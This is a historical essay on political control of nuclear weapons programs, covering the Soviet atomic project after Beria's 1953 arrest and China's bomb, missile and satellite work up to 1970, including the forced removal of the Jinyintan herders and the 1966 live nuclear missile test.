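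Beria still ran the atomic project after Stalin's death. Sudarikov's *The Soviet Leadership and the Change in the Country's Science and Technology Policy, 1945–1953* describes him as overseeing the missile industry as well. Nobody took over Stalin's role of approving the Special Committee's plans, and it was unclear who had inherited his command authority. For sixteen weeks Beria ran both the body that built and stored the bombs and the police who guarded its secrets and could arrest its staff.

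But he shared power with what Löwenhardt, Ozinga and van Ree describe as a small group of oligarchs who represented the security police, the party apparatus and the state bureaucracy. Most of them sat in the Presidium, the party's top body, which had ten full members.

In the spring, Beria reopened the case against the Kremlin doctors whom Stalin had accused of murdering their patients, banned torture, and proposed lifting restrictions on where citizens could live. His colleagues mostly agreed with these reforms but worried about how he was making them. According to Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, a study of succession struggles in the Soviet Union and China, Beria used the MVD as a private source of information on the party. His memoranda on Lithuania and Ukraine used police figures to criticize local party leaders, and the Ukrainian figures covered repressions carried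 out while Khrushchev ran the republic.

### The arrest of 26 June

It is still uncertain who first proposed arresting Beria. Nikita Khrushchev, who then ran the party's central apparatus, wrote in his memoirs that he canvassed the others one at a time, and that he gave up on Kliment Voroshilov, the head of state, when Voroshilov began by loudly praising Beria. Malenkov's assistant, Dmitry Sukhanov, gave an account that flatters Malenkov, in which Malenkov uncovered a conspiracy by Beria that included Khrushchev and forced Khrushchev to change sides. A party decision of February 1955, published by the Wilson Center (1955), claims that Malenkov acted under the influence of other Presidium members, but his rivals were then removing him as premier and had reason to belittle his part. Malenkov and Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, both later named Khrushchev as a fellow organizer, so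 it seems well established that he helped organize the arrest.

The plotters had the majority they needed to vote Beria out, but Khrushchev wrote that they did not dare, because Beria could have ordered his guards to arrest them as soon as anyone raised the subject. They needed armed men who did not answer to the MVD, and only the army had enough of them. Nikolai Bulganin, the defense minister, was in the plot. Beria had recently threatened to have him dismissed, which alarmed other members of the Presidium. Many officers hated Beria too. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the most famous Soviet commander of the war, believed Beria had once tried to have him arrested, and wrote that he gladly took on the job of arresting Beria. The high command as a whole was less eager, and one marshal refused before General Kirill Moskalenko accepted.

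On 26 June the officers waited in a room next to the Presidium's meeting. Malenkov's draft speech proposed only that Beria lose his post as deputy premier and take over the oil industry, and Anastas Mikoyan, the trade minister, said later that he had agreed to nothing more. By Khrushchev's account there was no formal vote. Malenkov lost his nerve and pressed a hidden button, and the officers came in. Several members jumped from their seats, and Zhukov had to tell them to sit down. He thought some of them took it for a military coup.

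The army had also prepared for a fight with the police. The commander of the Moscow military region, Pavel Artemyev, had served in the NKVD and supported Beria, so Zhukov suggested an exercise in Kalinin to get him out of the city. Moskalenko replaced him and brought two tank divisions into the capital. Troops surrounded the MVD's buildings. Around midnight, thirty armed officers relieved the Kremlin guards, and others drove Beria to a garrison and later to an underground bunker. The MVD did not try to rescue him.

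On 1 July Beria wrote from his cell to Malenkov, the premier, addressing him as "Dear Georgii" and calling his own behavior toward him inexcusable (Beria, 1953, *Letter from Beria to Malenkov, 1 July 1953*). The Central Committee, the larger body that formally had the right to remove Beria, met the next day and did not let him speak. A special court tried him in secret in December. Moskalenko, who had arrested him and helped interrogate him, was one of its eight judges. The official announcement gave 23 December as the date of both the sentence and the execution.

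### The Ministry of Medium Machine Building

The Presidium abolished the Special Committee at the same meeting where officers arrested Beria, its chairman. The First Chief Directorate and two sister agencies became the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name revealed nothing about its work. Military Review's *Thermonuclear summer of 53*, an unsigned article sympathetic to Beria, dates the ministry to the same day. It argues that Beria must have prepared the reorganization himself, since nobody could arrange so large a change overnight. That is a guess, and the plotters also had time to plan the change. Beria was still working on the project on the day of his arrest, when he signed an order about a new plant at the uranium enrichment works in the Urals.

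The new minister was Vyacheslav Malyshev, who had run the tank industry during the war. Boris Vannikov and Avraamy Zavenyagin, who had managed the First Chief Directorate from the beginning, became his deputies, despite Zavenyagin's NKVD past. But the atomic industry now had a minister who ran no police force and answered to the government like any other minister.

The new leaders apparently did not know what was in the project's files. The Presidium sent Nikolai Shatalin, a party official, to search the safes in Beria's government office for papers on what the minutes already call the "former" directorate. According to the CPSU Central Committee's *Beria is Condemned* (1953), Shatalin reported to the Central Committee on the evening of 3 July. He read out an inventory of women's underwear and a bodyguard's statement about Beria's mistresses, but described no atomic documents.

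### The hydrogen bomb charge

Malenkov opened the case against Beria on 2 July. He listed, among Beria's "criminal anti-state actions", a decision to set off a hydrogen bomb "without the knowledge of the Central Committee and the government", as quoted in Military Review.

Several witnesses support him. Andrei Sakharov, whose design the project was about to test, wrote in his memoirs that Malenkov knew nothing about the thermonuclear work before the arrest because Beria's circle kept it to themselves. Sakharov wrote that this shocked him. Vasily Makhnev, the Special Committee's secretary, said that Beria had also acted alone in ordering heavy water production, testing the R-5 rocket, and setting up KB-11, the weapons laboratory at Sarov.

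Makhnev is a poor witness, though, because he had worked beside Beria for eight years and needed to distance himself quickly. He was wrong about KB-11, or at best was talking about some later decision. *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, by Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, prints the government order of 9 April 1946 that founded the laboratory. The government had approved the hydrogen bomb too. David Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that in February 1950, after President Truman announced the American program, Beria sent Stalin two draft decrees on a Soviet hydrogen bomb and Stalin signed them straight away.

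Malenkov was not a complete outsider either, since he had sat on the Special Committee from the start. According to Holloway, after he became premier he received a memorandum reporting that the Americans appeared to have held a thermonuclear test. This does not prove that he knew how far the Soviet bomb had progressed, but he knew enough to ask about its progress.

So Beria probably did not bring the coming test before the Presidium, and to that extent the charge was accurate. He had gone on using powers that Stalin gave his committee in 1945. The charge was also convenient for Malenkov, who had been close to Beria for years and needed to explain why he had noticed nothing.

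Marxistarkiv's *Sovjetiska partiledningen om utrensningen av Berija* gives a Swedish translation of the Central Committee's resolution of 7 July, which accuses Beria of putting the MVD above the party, spying on the leaders, and planning to abandon socialism in East Germany. The resolution does not mention the bomb among his offenses, though it counts atomic energy among the nation's achievements. Secrecy may explain the omission, since the text went out to party organizations across the country.

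### The test of 12 August

Malenkov soon made political use of the bomb himself. Gascoigne (1953), in *Telegram from British Ambassador to the Soviet Union*, reported to London on 9 August that Malenkov had publicly announced that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet bomb had not yet been tested, and Malenkov would have had to explain any failure.

The bomb exploded on a tower near Semipalatinsk at 7:30 a.m. on 12 August. Its yield was about 400,000 tons of TNT, roughly twenty times that of the 1949 bomb. It used Sakharov's design, which alternates layers of fusion fuel and uranium. American monitors detected the explosion. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in a statement reproduced by ICAAD that his agency received information about it that night, and that later evidence indicated both fission and thermonuclear reactions.

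The test took place forty-seven days after the arrest, and there is no sign that the change of leadership delayed it. KB-11 had drawn up its list of staff for the test site on 3 April, and a party went out at the end of May to inspect the buildings. On 25 June Zavenyagin, Igor Kurchatov, Yuli Khariton and the laboratory's director sent Beria a detailed progress note on the bomb. The arrest did not affect the people who were by then handling the main technical problems. Military Review reports that David Fishman, one of the designers, was fixing a lamp to the top of the test tower when a colleague rang the field telephone and advised him to climb down before hearing the news of the arrest, so that he wouldn't fall. It also says that the preparations went on at the same pace.

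The serious delay had happened earlier, under Beria. In March 1950 Zavenyagin had proposed testing Sakharov's design in June 1952, but the test took place fourteen months late. After the arrest the designers moved on to a more powerful, two-stage type, in which a fission bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. They tested it in November 1955, with a yield equivalent to 1.6 million tons of TNT. Nobody can say whether they would have done so sooner under Beria. Holloway thinks they were spurred by an American test in the Pacific in the spring of 1954, which had nothing to do with who ran the ministry.

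### Who kept the warheads

Under Beria, the armed forces had run the Semipalatinsk test range, but KB-11 had kept custody of the bombs. After Beria's arrest, Makhnev told the leadership that Beria had done everything he could to keep the military away from the weapon, and urged them to involve the defense ministry and the service commanders.

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building inherited KB-11 and its finished bombs, which the armed forces then acquired in stages. The clearest date is for the RDS-27, a hydrogen bomb that a Tu-16 bomber dropped in a test on 6 November 1955. The type then went to the Air Force, and Military Review calls it the first thermonuclear weapon in Soviet military service. The armed forces may have received ordinary atomic bombs a little earlier, but that date is less certain. The defense ministry's Twelfth Main Directorate, which stores Russia's warheads today,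 took shape only in the late 1950s.

The army, which had held no seat on the Special Committee, also gained a say in the program. In November 1955 the chief of the general staff, Kurchatov, Khariton and the atomic minister signed a letter to the party leadership requesting a date for the two-stage test.

### Did the bomb give Beria power?

It is easy to assume that whoever controls a state's nuclear weapons also controls the state. Beria came closer to testing this than anyone else in Soviet history, and he lost everything in an afternoon. He could have tried to use the bomb in several ways:

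- He could have threatened to set one off during a coup. Holloway, whom Torigian quotes, mentions "some anxiety" about this among the leaders. But Beria's rivals worked in the same few buildings in Moscow as he did, and dropping a bomb anywhere would have needed an aircraft and crew from Bulganin's air force. There is no evidence that he tried.
- He could have kept his colleagues ignorant. He did this, if Sakharov is right about Malenkov, but it left them more suspicious and did not make them obey him.
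- He could have turned success into prestige. Pavel Sudoplatov, who had handled atomic intelligence for him, thought that this was the main reason for his fall, because members of the Central Committee who knew about the atomic work admired him for it. Sudoplatov was a loyal subordinate, and may have preferred to think that his chief fell because of his achievements.
- He could have called on the managers and scientists he had protected. None of them is known to have helped him. Makhnev testified against him, and Zavenyagin was one of the speakers at the plenum that condemned him.

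Bulganin told the Central Committee that Beria had been secretly collecting "material of a military nature" about rocket weapons, but Beria supervised missile development and would be expected to have such material. Khrushchev also hinted to Malenkov that Beria was bringing special divisions to Moscow. Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup, and Molotov later called the accusation foolishness that he and the others had believed.

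The plotters feared the police much more than the bomb. Notes for Malenkov's speech on the day of the arrest include the complaint that "comrades are unsure of who is listening to whom". Bulganin said that the Presidium had seized recordings of five of its own members. Beria denied ordering any eavesdropping. Khrushchev and Malenkov had been afraid to talk at Malenkov's home, and they admitted in 1957 that nobody had been listening in there, but they could not have known that in 1953. The plotters' precautions on 26 June were against the guards, the MVD's buildings and a police sympathizer in command of the Moscow region.

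Khrushchev, who won the struggle for the leadership, had helped to bring down Beria without knowing much about the weapons that Beria's project made. He got his first full briefing on nuclear weapons only in September 1953, when he became the party's first secretary. He said that after learning the facts he "couldn't sleep for several days", according to PBS's *Russian Politicians, Officials and Administrators*.

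The leaders then tightened their control over the security services but left the atomic complex in one piece, with mostly the same managers and scientists. They ordered the MVD to cut 8,704 staff that summer and made an army general one of its deputy ministers. In February 1954 they gave state security to a committee, the KGB, instead of a ministry. Lazar Kaganovich explained that a committee was a department of the party and would be easier to control.

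## How China's party and army built the bomb, the missile and the satellite, 1955–1970

China's leaders decided to build an atomic bomb about eighteen months after Beria's arrest. The premier, a marshal and an industrial ministry ran the work, and no police chief was ever in charge of it. By 1970 China had atomic and hydrogen bombs, missiles and a satellite, which Chinese histories group under the name "two bombs, one satellite".

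### Soviet help and its withdrawal

On 14 January 1955 Premier Zhou Enlai questioned the geologist Li Siguang and the physicist Qian Sanqiang about uranium deposits, reactors and the principle of the bomb (Jiao and Sun 2025, *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields*). The next day the Communist Party's top leaders decided to go ahead with the bomb. The United States had threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Korean War, and Mao Zedong said in 1956 that China must have the bomb if it did not want to be bullied.

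In July 1955 China's leaders chose two economic officials, Chen Yun and Bo Yibo, and a soldier, Nie Rongzhen, to supervise the nuclear program. In 1956 they created a ministry to run the uranium mines, the plants and the weapons research. It was renamed the Second Ministry of Machine Building in 1958, a name that, like that of its Soviet counterpart, did not reveal its purpose. The ministry shared control of the main physics institute with the Academy of Sciences but had more say. According to *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system* (Chen, 2025), the national science plan of 1956 mentioned only the peaceful use of atomic energy because the work needed a public description, but the plan implicitly included the bomb.

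In 1954 Khrushchev told the Chinese that a bomb of their own would be a waste, since the Soviet Union could protect them. In April 1955 the Soviet government agreed to supply only a research reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. In October 1957 it promised help with the weapons themselves. Jiao and Sun attribute the change to a power struggle in Moscow that year, in which China had backed Khrushchev. The Soviet Union sent nearly a thousand specialists, who helped with uranium mining, a fuel-rod factory and the test site.

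The Soviet Union never delivered the sample bomb it had promised China. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it was withholding the sample and the drawings to avoid disturbing test-ban talks in Geneva. By then the two governments had quarreled over military bases and Taiwan. Moscow recalled its specialists in July 1960, and the last of the military ones left by the end of August. The departing specialists took blueprints and shredded drawings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Factory' emerges from cloud of secrecy*. Mao called the Soviet refusal excellent, saying the debt would have been hard to repay.

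### Nie Rongzhen's commission

Nie, by now a marshal, had headed the army's side of the work since 1958 through a new Commission of Science and Technology for National Defense, which he led until 1970. According to Erickson (2014), *China's space development history*, the commission reported directly to the Politburo and the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces.

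The commission's leading missile specialist was Qian Xuesen, who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and had advised the US Army Air Forces. The United States deported him in 1955, during its anti-Communist campaigns. In China he persuaded the military leadership to put missiles ahead of aircraft by arguing that no Chinese bomber could reach Moscow or Washington. In 1962 he promoted an American scheduling method, first used on the Polaris submarine missile, that put every task in a program on a single flow chart.

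Nie's main difficulty was that three organizations held the skills he needed: the defense ministry's missile academy, the Second Ministry and the Academy of Sciences. In 1961 he said they must be "twisted into one rope", and his commission set up two joint groups to connect them. According to Chen, the groups also changed how scientists received their assignments. Previously, officials had simply given an institute a problem to solve. Now the weapons organizations explained the technical background and worked with the institute to identify the real obstacle. This was a limited exception to secrecy, of the kind Compton had asked for in Chicago and the designers at KB-11 never got.

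### Whether a starving country should go on

The Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive to industrialize rapidly, had by then helped to cause a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In May 1961 the Second Ministry nevertheless proposed a bomb test in 1964. That summer, officials meeting at Beidaihe, the leadership's seaside resort, argued over whether to continue the weapons program.

The departments that manufactured weapons wanted to suspend the nuclear program and put the money into conventional arms. Officials responsible for the economy wanted to wait until it had recovered a little. The defense research departments replied that stopping halfway was the worst choice, because people and knowledge would scatter. Nie stressed the strategic importance of the bomb, and Zhou said that only a country with its own missiles and nuclear weapons could stop an enemy from using them. Li Xuge, an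 army officer under the general who later commanded the first test, said in his recollections that those who wanted to stop had a reasonable case, because output had collapsed.

On 20 August Nie sent Mao a report arguing that China should continue work on both the bomb and the missile. Mao, Zhou and the foreign minister, Chen Yi, supported it. Chen is remembered as saying that China should build the bomb even if it had to pawn its trousers. General Zhang Aiping then toured the plants, and in November he reported that a bomb was possible in 1964 if the project's basic needs were met.

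The party had already issued an order in the project's favor, which suggests that Mao and Zhou had made up their minds before the argument was over. In the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961), dated 16 July, they told other agencies to give the Second Ministry what it lacked:

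- 86 senior researchers and engineers, 14 factory or mine directors and party secretaries, and 78 officials of lower rank, all to be in place before October
- priority in choosing students and graduates, and courses at two universities to train specialists for the ministry
- several established machinery and instrument factories, a team from the Coal Ministry that was experienced in sinking shafts, and first call on the output of other factories
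- about 50 doctors and medical researchers, the use of a Beijing hospital, and a large sanatorium belonging to the trade unions
- military transport for all the ministry's freight, to protect secrecy and keep deliveries on time

The numbers are small because even shaft-sinkers were so scarce that the Central Committee had to intervene to provide a team of them. The order went to the party groups inside the planning bodies, the ministries and the trade unions, so the party was instructing its own members. The order gave the police no task. Stalin's 1945 decree had let Beria's committee decide how much labor and material it needed, whereas the Second Ministry received a fixed list.

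In July 1963 the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63*, described a broad weapons program that diverted China's limited scientific and technical resources from the rest of the economy. In Hong Kong, then a British colony, the newspaper owner and novelist Louis Cha argued in print that China should put its people's livelihood first, and pro-Beijing newspapers attacked him for it.

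### The Central Special Committee

In 1962 the Second Ministry submitted a two-year plan for a test in 1964. Mao approved it and wrote that everyone must cooperate to do the job well. The Politburo then set up the fifteen-member Central Special Committee, chaired by Zhou (Chen lists the members).

Seven were vice-premiers. Li Fuchun, Li Xiannian and Bo Yibo handled planning, finance and the economy. He Long and Nie were marshals, Luo Ruiqing was chief of the army's General Staff, and Lu Dingyi ran party propaganda. The other seven, who held the rank of minister, included Liu Jie of the Second Ministry, Zhang Aiping, and the heads of the ministries that made metals, chemicals and machinery.

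The committee's authority over other ministries came from this membership. It could move people, materials and money as the project required, and check that plans were carried out. If the bomb needed a special alloy or solvent, the minister who had to supply it was on the committee, and so were the men who controlled his budget. Zhou could settle disputes there without sending them up to Mao. The committee had little organization of its own compared with a research institute, and it met at intervals. At its second meeting, on 29 November 1962, it gave the atomic bomb priority over other advanced weapons. Its ninth meeting was in September 1964.

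The Chinese committee had several soldiers but no scientists, and the serving minister of public security, Xie Fuzhi, was not a member. Beria's Special Committee had included two physicists and two NKVD men besides Beria, but nobody from the army.

Luo Ruiqing is the nearest exception. He was minister of public security from 1949 to 1959, and histories generally name him as head of the committee's office, which handled business between meetings. But by 1962 he had left the police for the General Staff, and his known work for the committee was that of a staff officer. He sent Mao the report on the first test, organized its air defenses, and conferred with Zhou in Beijing while others ran the site. He did not command the police who guarded the weapons plant, and he answered to Zhou, who had run the government since 1949.

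### From a question to a test

In April 1964 the committee put Zhang Aiping in charge of a command for the first nuclear test, which reported directly to Zhou. In August Zhang rehearsed every part of the test except the explosion and gave Zhou the result over a special telephone line. This account comes from *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, ThePrint's extract from a book by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel.

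Some members of the committee wanted to test that October and others the next spring. They debated the date on 16 and 17 September without deciding. On 21 September Zhou explained the choices to Mao in a letter published as *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964). If they tested that year, the best period was mid-October to early November, and the site needed at least twenty days' notice. If they waited until April or May, they could follow the test with a bomb dropped from an aircraft, but the crews would have to prepare for winter on the site. A longer delay would let them build a second set of plants first. Zhou asked for an answer by the 24th.

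Mao chose the early date, saying that since the bomb would scare people, China might as well test it sooner. The leaders then moved the test from early to mid-October because foreign guests would be in China for National Day. Zhou ordered that only eight people know the timing. He also made up the code words, calling the bomb "Miss Qiu", the tower her "dressing table" and the detonator her "braid".

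Zhang's report that everything was ready reached Beijing by plane. *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (1964) records that Zhou forwarded it to Mao and seven others at 1:30 a.m. on 11 October and proposed letting the commanders on the site choose the day and hour of the test, between 15 and 20 October, according to the weather. Zhou asked Luo to have the General Staff check the air defenses. He put Liu Jie, the minister who had built the bomb, in charge of moving documents and equipment to safety and protecting secrecy.

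The bomb exploded at Lop Nur, in the western desert, at three in the afternoon on 16 October 1964. It was an implosion bomb made with enriched uranium, with a yield equivalent to about 22,000 tons of TNT. Zhang telephoned Zhou with the news. In remarks published by the Wilson Center, Zhou described a similar division of labor for the second test, in May 1965: Mao decided to go ahead, the committee set the date, and the on-site command handled the details.

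Chinese memoirs describe Zhou as questioning engineers closely about single parts and possible failures. His questions to Li and Qian in 1955 fit this description, as do the direct telephone line and the full rehearsal. Beria also questioned specialists in person, but he threatened them with prison as well.

### The hydrogen bomb, the missile and the satellite

Soon after the first test, Zhou told Zhang that the leadership wanted a bomb dropped from the air in 1965, a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. The project met all three dates. Mao and Zhou authorized the October 1966 missile test, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*. The first full hydrogen bomb exploded on 17 June 1967 (Yu and Zheng 2015, *How Cold War China Built "Two Bombs, One Satellite"*).

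Chinese engineers began their missile work by copying a Soviet short-range missile, and they launched the copy in November 1960. In June 1964 they successfully launched a longer-range missile of their own design, and a version of it entered service in 1966.

The satellite took longer because it began as a political gesture. Impressed by the Soviet launch of Sputnik, Mao announced on 17 May 1958 that China would have a satellite too. He said it should weigh at least two tons, unlike the American "chicken egg". Kulacki and Lewis (2009) write in *A Place for One's Mat* that the Academy of Sciences drew up a fairly cautious plan, beginning with a small research rocket, but the Great Leap overrode it, and "launch a satellite" became a slogan for exaggerated targets in everything from grain to factory building. They warn that political authorities vet the Chinese histories such accounts rely on,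 so the stories are probably incomplete.

The satellite project made little progress until the end of 1964, when the space physicist Zhao Jiuzhang wrote to Zhou. Zhao argued that a satellite would directly serve the military and that satellite and intercontinental missile work would help each other. This gave the project a defense purpose, and work resumed. After the hydrogen bomb worked, the Central Special Committee concentrated on missiles and satellites, and Zhou passed much of the authority over nuclear work down to the Second Ministry and the defense offices. On 24 April 1970 China became the fifth country to launch a satellite. It weighed about 173 kilograms, far less than the two tons Mao had wanted but more than the first satellites of the other four countries combined.

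### Guards, letters and postings

The police played a large part in the Chinese project by guarding it, whereas Beria's old ministry had also built the plants and run the camps that supplied the labor. The best account comes from Yin Shusheng, who served in the public security bureau of Qinghai, the high-altitude province where the Second Ministry built its first weapons plant, Factory 221. In *The Agony of Jinyintan*, first published in a Chinese journal in 2012, Yin (2021) says that the provincial bureau set up a special department for the factory with help from the Ministry of Public Security. A second bureau, unknown to outsiders, worked inside the factory.

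Soldiers guarded every building. Workers from different units took different routes to their jobs and could not discuss their work with one another, and only a few experts and leaders had passes for the whole site. Censors secretly read the mail. People who leaked information, usually by accident, could be criticized, dismissed, sent to a labor camp or given a criminal sentence. Families did not know where their relatives were or what they did. Yin says that most employees still did not know what they were making when the first bomb went off.

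The state assigned graduates and staff to their jobs, and the project's managers took whom they wanted. Between 1959 and July 1965 the main physics institute transferred 914 scientists and technicians to other parts of the nuclear program. The ministry's weapons institute received leading physicists such as Wang Ganchang, Peng Huanwu and Deng Jiaxian. According to *Factory 221* (Liu, 2015), Dong Zhiyong, a 22-year-old in a transport unit, thought he was going to grow potatoes when he was posted to the factory in 1958. Many scientists were proud to serve, and some had given up good positions abroad to return to China, but it would have been hard for any of them to refuse.

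Nie and Zhou had protected the project's budget and priority, but they could not reliably protect its people from political campaigns. Chen counts the campaign against "right deviation", which followed criticism of the Great Leap in 1959, among the blows the nuclear program had to survive. The worst came ten years later, during the Cultural Revolution, when investigators at Factory 221 persecuted more than 4,000 employees.

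### The herders of Jinyintan

The factory stood on Jinyintan, a grassland where Tibetan and Mongolian herders lived. Construction began in August 1958, according to *Once Secret, China's Atomic City Opens Its Doors to History* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a report on the museum now on the site. That summer the police were already arresting people in the surrounding county, Haiyan, which had about 19,000 inhabitants.

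They arrested 734 people, most of them herders, for plotting a rebellion. The evidence was that 631 of them belonged to teams of armed wolf hunters, which the county's party committee and police had organized a few years earlier to protect the livestock. Only 63 of the accused appeared in court. The public security bureau set the sentences, and judges wrote verdicts to match. Seventeen people died under interrogation. The rule was to give the young long terms, so that they could not rebel after their release, and the old shorter ones, since they would die in prison anyway.

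On 20 October the authorities began to clear the site. Yin puts the number removed at 1,715 households, or 9,325 people, and the Los Angeles Times attributes the same number of households to the Chinese government. Huanqiu, a state-run news site, gives 1,279 households and more than 6,700 people, and describes them as saddling their horses and leaving their ancestral land for the nuclear cause. In Yin's account they had two or three days' notice, and some had only one night. Each family could take three animals to carry its belongings. Armed police and militia escorted the families and abused them on the way.

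One group of 2,183 walked for 26 days to Qilian county, through a blizzard in the mountains. About 20,000 of their animals died. Another 2,649 people went to Gangcha county, and more than 400 died on the way. The toll for the Qilian group is uncertain. Yin says that the county's register listed 879 arrivals and concludes that 304 people had died, but 2,183 minus 879 is 1,304. Either a digit is missing from his death toll or some families ended up elsewhere. In 1963 the county refused to let his investigating team visit the settlements. The survivors lost their herds to state ranches and became hired hands.

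Yin blames the Great Leap first for the arrests and removals. In 1958 the province was forcing herders into collectives, put down a revolt against this in April, and arrested more than 49,000 people. Without a weapons plant nearby, many of the Haiyan arrests would probably still have happened, but the removals would not have. The plant also gave local officials a reason not to reopen the cases. When Yin's team investigated in 1963, the accepted view was that both the arrests and the removals had helped to keep the nuclear base safe. The authorities cleared everyone in the wolf-hunting case only after the party changed course in December 1978. By then most of the people arrested had starved or been tortured to death in the labor farms.

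## China's live nuclear missile test and the Cultural Revolution, 1966–1971

Factory 221, the weapons plant on the herders' former grassland, supplied the warhead for the most dangerous test of the Chinese program. On 27 October 1966 a missile carried the warhead across western China, endangering people who did not know about the test, and it exploded on target. In 1969 officials at the plant began a mass persecution of its managers and scientists. No court or legislature could object to the test or the persecution.

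### The flight

The missile was a Dongfeng-2A, almost 21 meters long and weighing about 30 tons at takeoff. The earlier version could not reach 1,000 kilometers, so the engineers gave the 2A a stronger engine. They also replaced the radio guidance with an inertial system, which steers by measuring the missile's own motion.

*Qian Xuesen and development and testing of Chinese missile nuclear weapons* (Jiang, 2025) gives the fullest account of the test. The engine fired just after nine in the morning at the Jiuquan launch base in the Gobi desert. The missile flew 894 kilometers, and the warhead exploded over the Lop Nur test site about nine minutes after launch. Its yield of about 12,000 tons of TNT matched the designers' calculations. The warhead exploded 569 meters above the target, according to Our China Story's *China's first nuclear-armed missile successfully detonated*.

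Premier Zhou Enlai gave permission by telephone to load the propellant. According to Yu and Zheng, everyone except seven men in an underground control room left the site half an hour before the launch. Chinese writers celebrate the seven as heroes, though they were sheltered and knew what the missile was carrying.

A week later Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who had supervised the test, inspected the ground below the explosion, where the heat had turned the surface to glass. He was delighted with the accuracy. Jiang's article, published almost sixty years after the test, replaces the miss distances with blank symbols.

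### Why the warhead was live

China had already dropped a nuclear bomb from an aircraft in May 1965, but American or Soviet fighters could easily have shot down its bombers. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists quotes a 2011 Chinese history saying that the leaders feared an attack before they had a usable weapon. They therefore wanted a nuclear missile urgently, though this didn't require them to fly one with a live warhead.

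The Second Ministry, which built the bombs, first proposed a safer plan. It would fly the missile without nuclear fuel, which the engineers called a "cold" test, and explode a warhead separately underground. Zhou agreed. In mid-December 1965, specialists at the ministry's weapons institute objected that an underground explosion could not show whether a warhead would work after a real flight. They asked for a live warhead on a full-range missile, though they worried that the missile might not be safe enough. Nie warned against deciding lightly. Zhou told the agencies to draw up and compare several plans, and they concluded that the live flight was the best test.

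The idea came from the weapons scientists, and neither the premier nor the marshal favored it at first. On 11 March 1966 the Central Special Committee, which Zhou chaired, approved a staged test. The engineers first had to prove the safety systems and fly the missile without a live warhead, and the committee would then decide whether to use one. Zhou made the Seventh Ministry, which built the missiles, responsible for keeping the missile in the air. The Second Ministry had to guarantee that there would be no nuclear explosion if it fell.

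Kulacki writes that Zhou admitted at the end of that meeting that it would be a crime against the Chinese people if the worst happened. According to the history Kulacki quotes, nobody clapped and people left quietly. This account may be embellished, but the committee approved the test in stages, which shows that it took the danger seriously.

### The preparations

Secrecy made the job harder. The bomb had a higher classification than the missile, so the missile engineers could describe their work to the bomb designers but could learn nothing about the bomb. They had to design a nose for a bomb they had never seen and whose measurements they did not have. Qian Xuesen, the missile program's chief scientist, took the problem to his superiors, who allowed a small group access. In the summer of 1965, a party of missile designers visited Factory 221, saw the bomb, and found that it would fit with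 10 millimeters to spare if they moved some cables.

The designers also shook, spun and heated the warhead's components, and drove a warhead several hundred kilometers by road to test how it withstood transport. The Dongfeng-2A first flew in November 1965, and seven more launches followed in less than two months. One of the eight failed, and the engineers then modified the missile to make it more reliable.

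In October 1966 they ran the three trials the committee had demanded. On 7 October the missile's self-destruct system blew it up in flight, as planned. On 13 and 16 October, missiles carrying warheads without nuclear fuel flew successfully.

Zhou called the committee together again on 20 October and asked whether the self-destruct system was reliable. Qian and Li Jue, a deputy minister of the Second Ministry, told him that they had simulated it many times and had now used it to blow up a real missile. Zhou sent Nie to Jiuquan to take charge. Mao also authorized the test, according to Kulacki.

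### The people under the path

At the meeting on 20 October, Qian told Zhou that the chance of the missile falling on the area around Liuyuan, a railway town in Gansu province, was six in 100,000. He said this was a lower risk than flying on the KLM airliner Zhou had taken to Africa.

This comparison was misleading because it covered only one place, and the missile could have come down anywhere along 894 kilometers. The chance that it would fail somewhere was much higher. If that chance was still one in eight, as in the first series of flights, then by Qian's number only about one failing missile in 2,000 would have hit Liuyuan. The modifications and the successful October flights had probably improved the odds, but three flights were too few to establish high reliability. The self-destruct system and the Second Ministry's work to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion provided stronger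 protection. A disaster on the scale Zhou feared would have required both the missile and the warhead's safety devices to fail.

It is unclear what anyone did to protect the people under the missile's path. Jiang's account is detailed enough to give the missile's diameter to the millimeter, but it mentions no warning or evacuation, and neither does Kulacki's. Some people may still have been moved, but the omission suggests that the histories have paid them little attention. Secrecy also made a public warning unlikely. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, writes that even the soldiers who supported the Lop Nur test site never learned about the radiation risks, probably because of the same secrecy.

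The leaders were weighing this danger against the much larger one of nuclear war, and nobody from the railway town had a say in the comparison. Zhou had told military planners in May 1965 that China would eventually win world peace no matter how many people died in a nuclear war (*Zhou Enlai's Speech at the War Planning Meeting*, 1965). A small risk to one town looks acceptable if you expect that kind of war.

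### The Soviet and American tests

The Soviet Union had run a similar risk ten years earlier. On 2 February 1956 an R-5M missile carried a live warhead about 1,200 kilometers over Soviet territory, from the Kapustin Yar range near the Volga to the desert near the Aral Sea. (Yu and Zheng date the first Soviet test of this kind to 1955, which appears to be a mistake.) The R-5M was the nuclear version of the rocket that Beria's secretary had accused him of testing without permission. Beria had been dead for two years by then, and the test took place under the leaders who had arrested him.

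The United States carried out its test over the Pacific on 6 May 1962, when the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead, which exploded near Christmas Island with a yield of roughly 600,000 tons of TNT. Yu and Zheng date the first American test to 1958, probably because the United States that year launched nuclear warheads on rockets from Johnston Island, also in the Pacific, but those were experiments with high-altitude explosions.

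American rockets were not especially reliable either. In 1962 safety officers had to destroy several nuclear-armed Thor rockets during launch attempts from Johnston Island. One was still on the launch pad, and its destruction contaminated part of the island with plutonium. None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion, which suggests that the Chinese engineers had some reason to trust their own safety devices.

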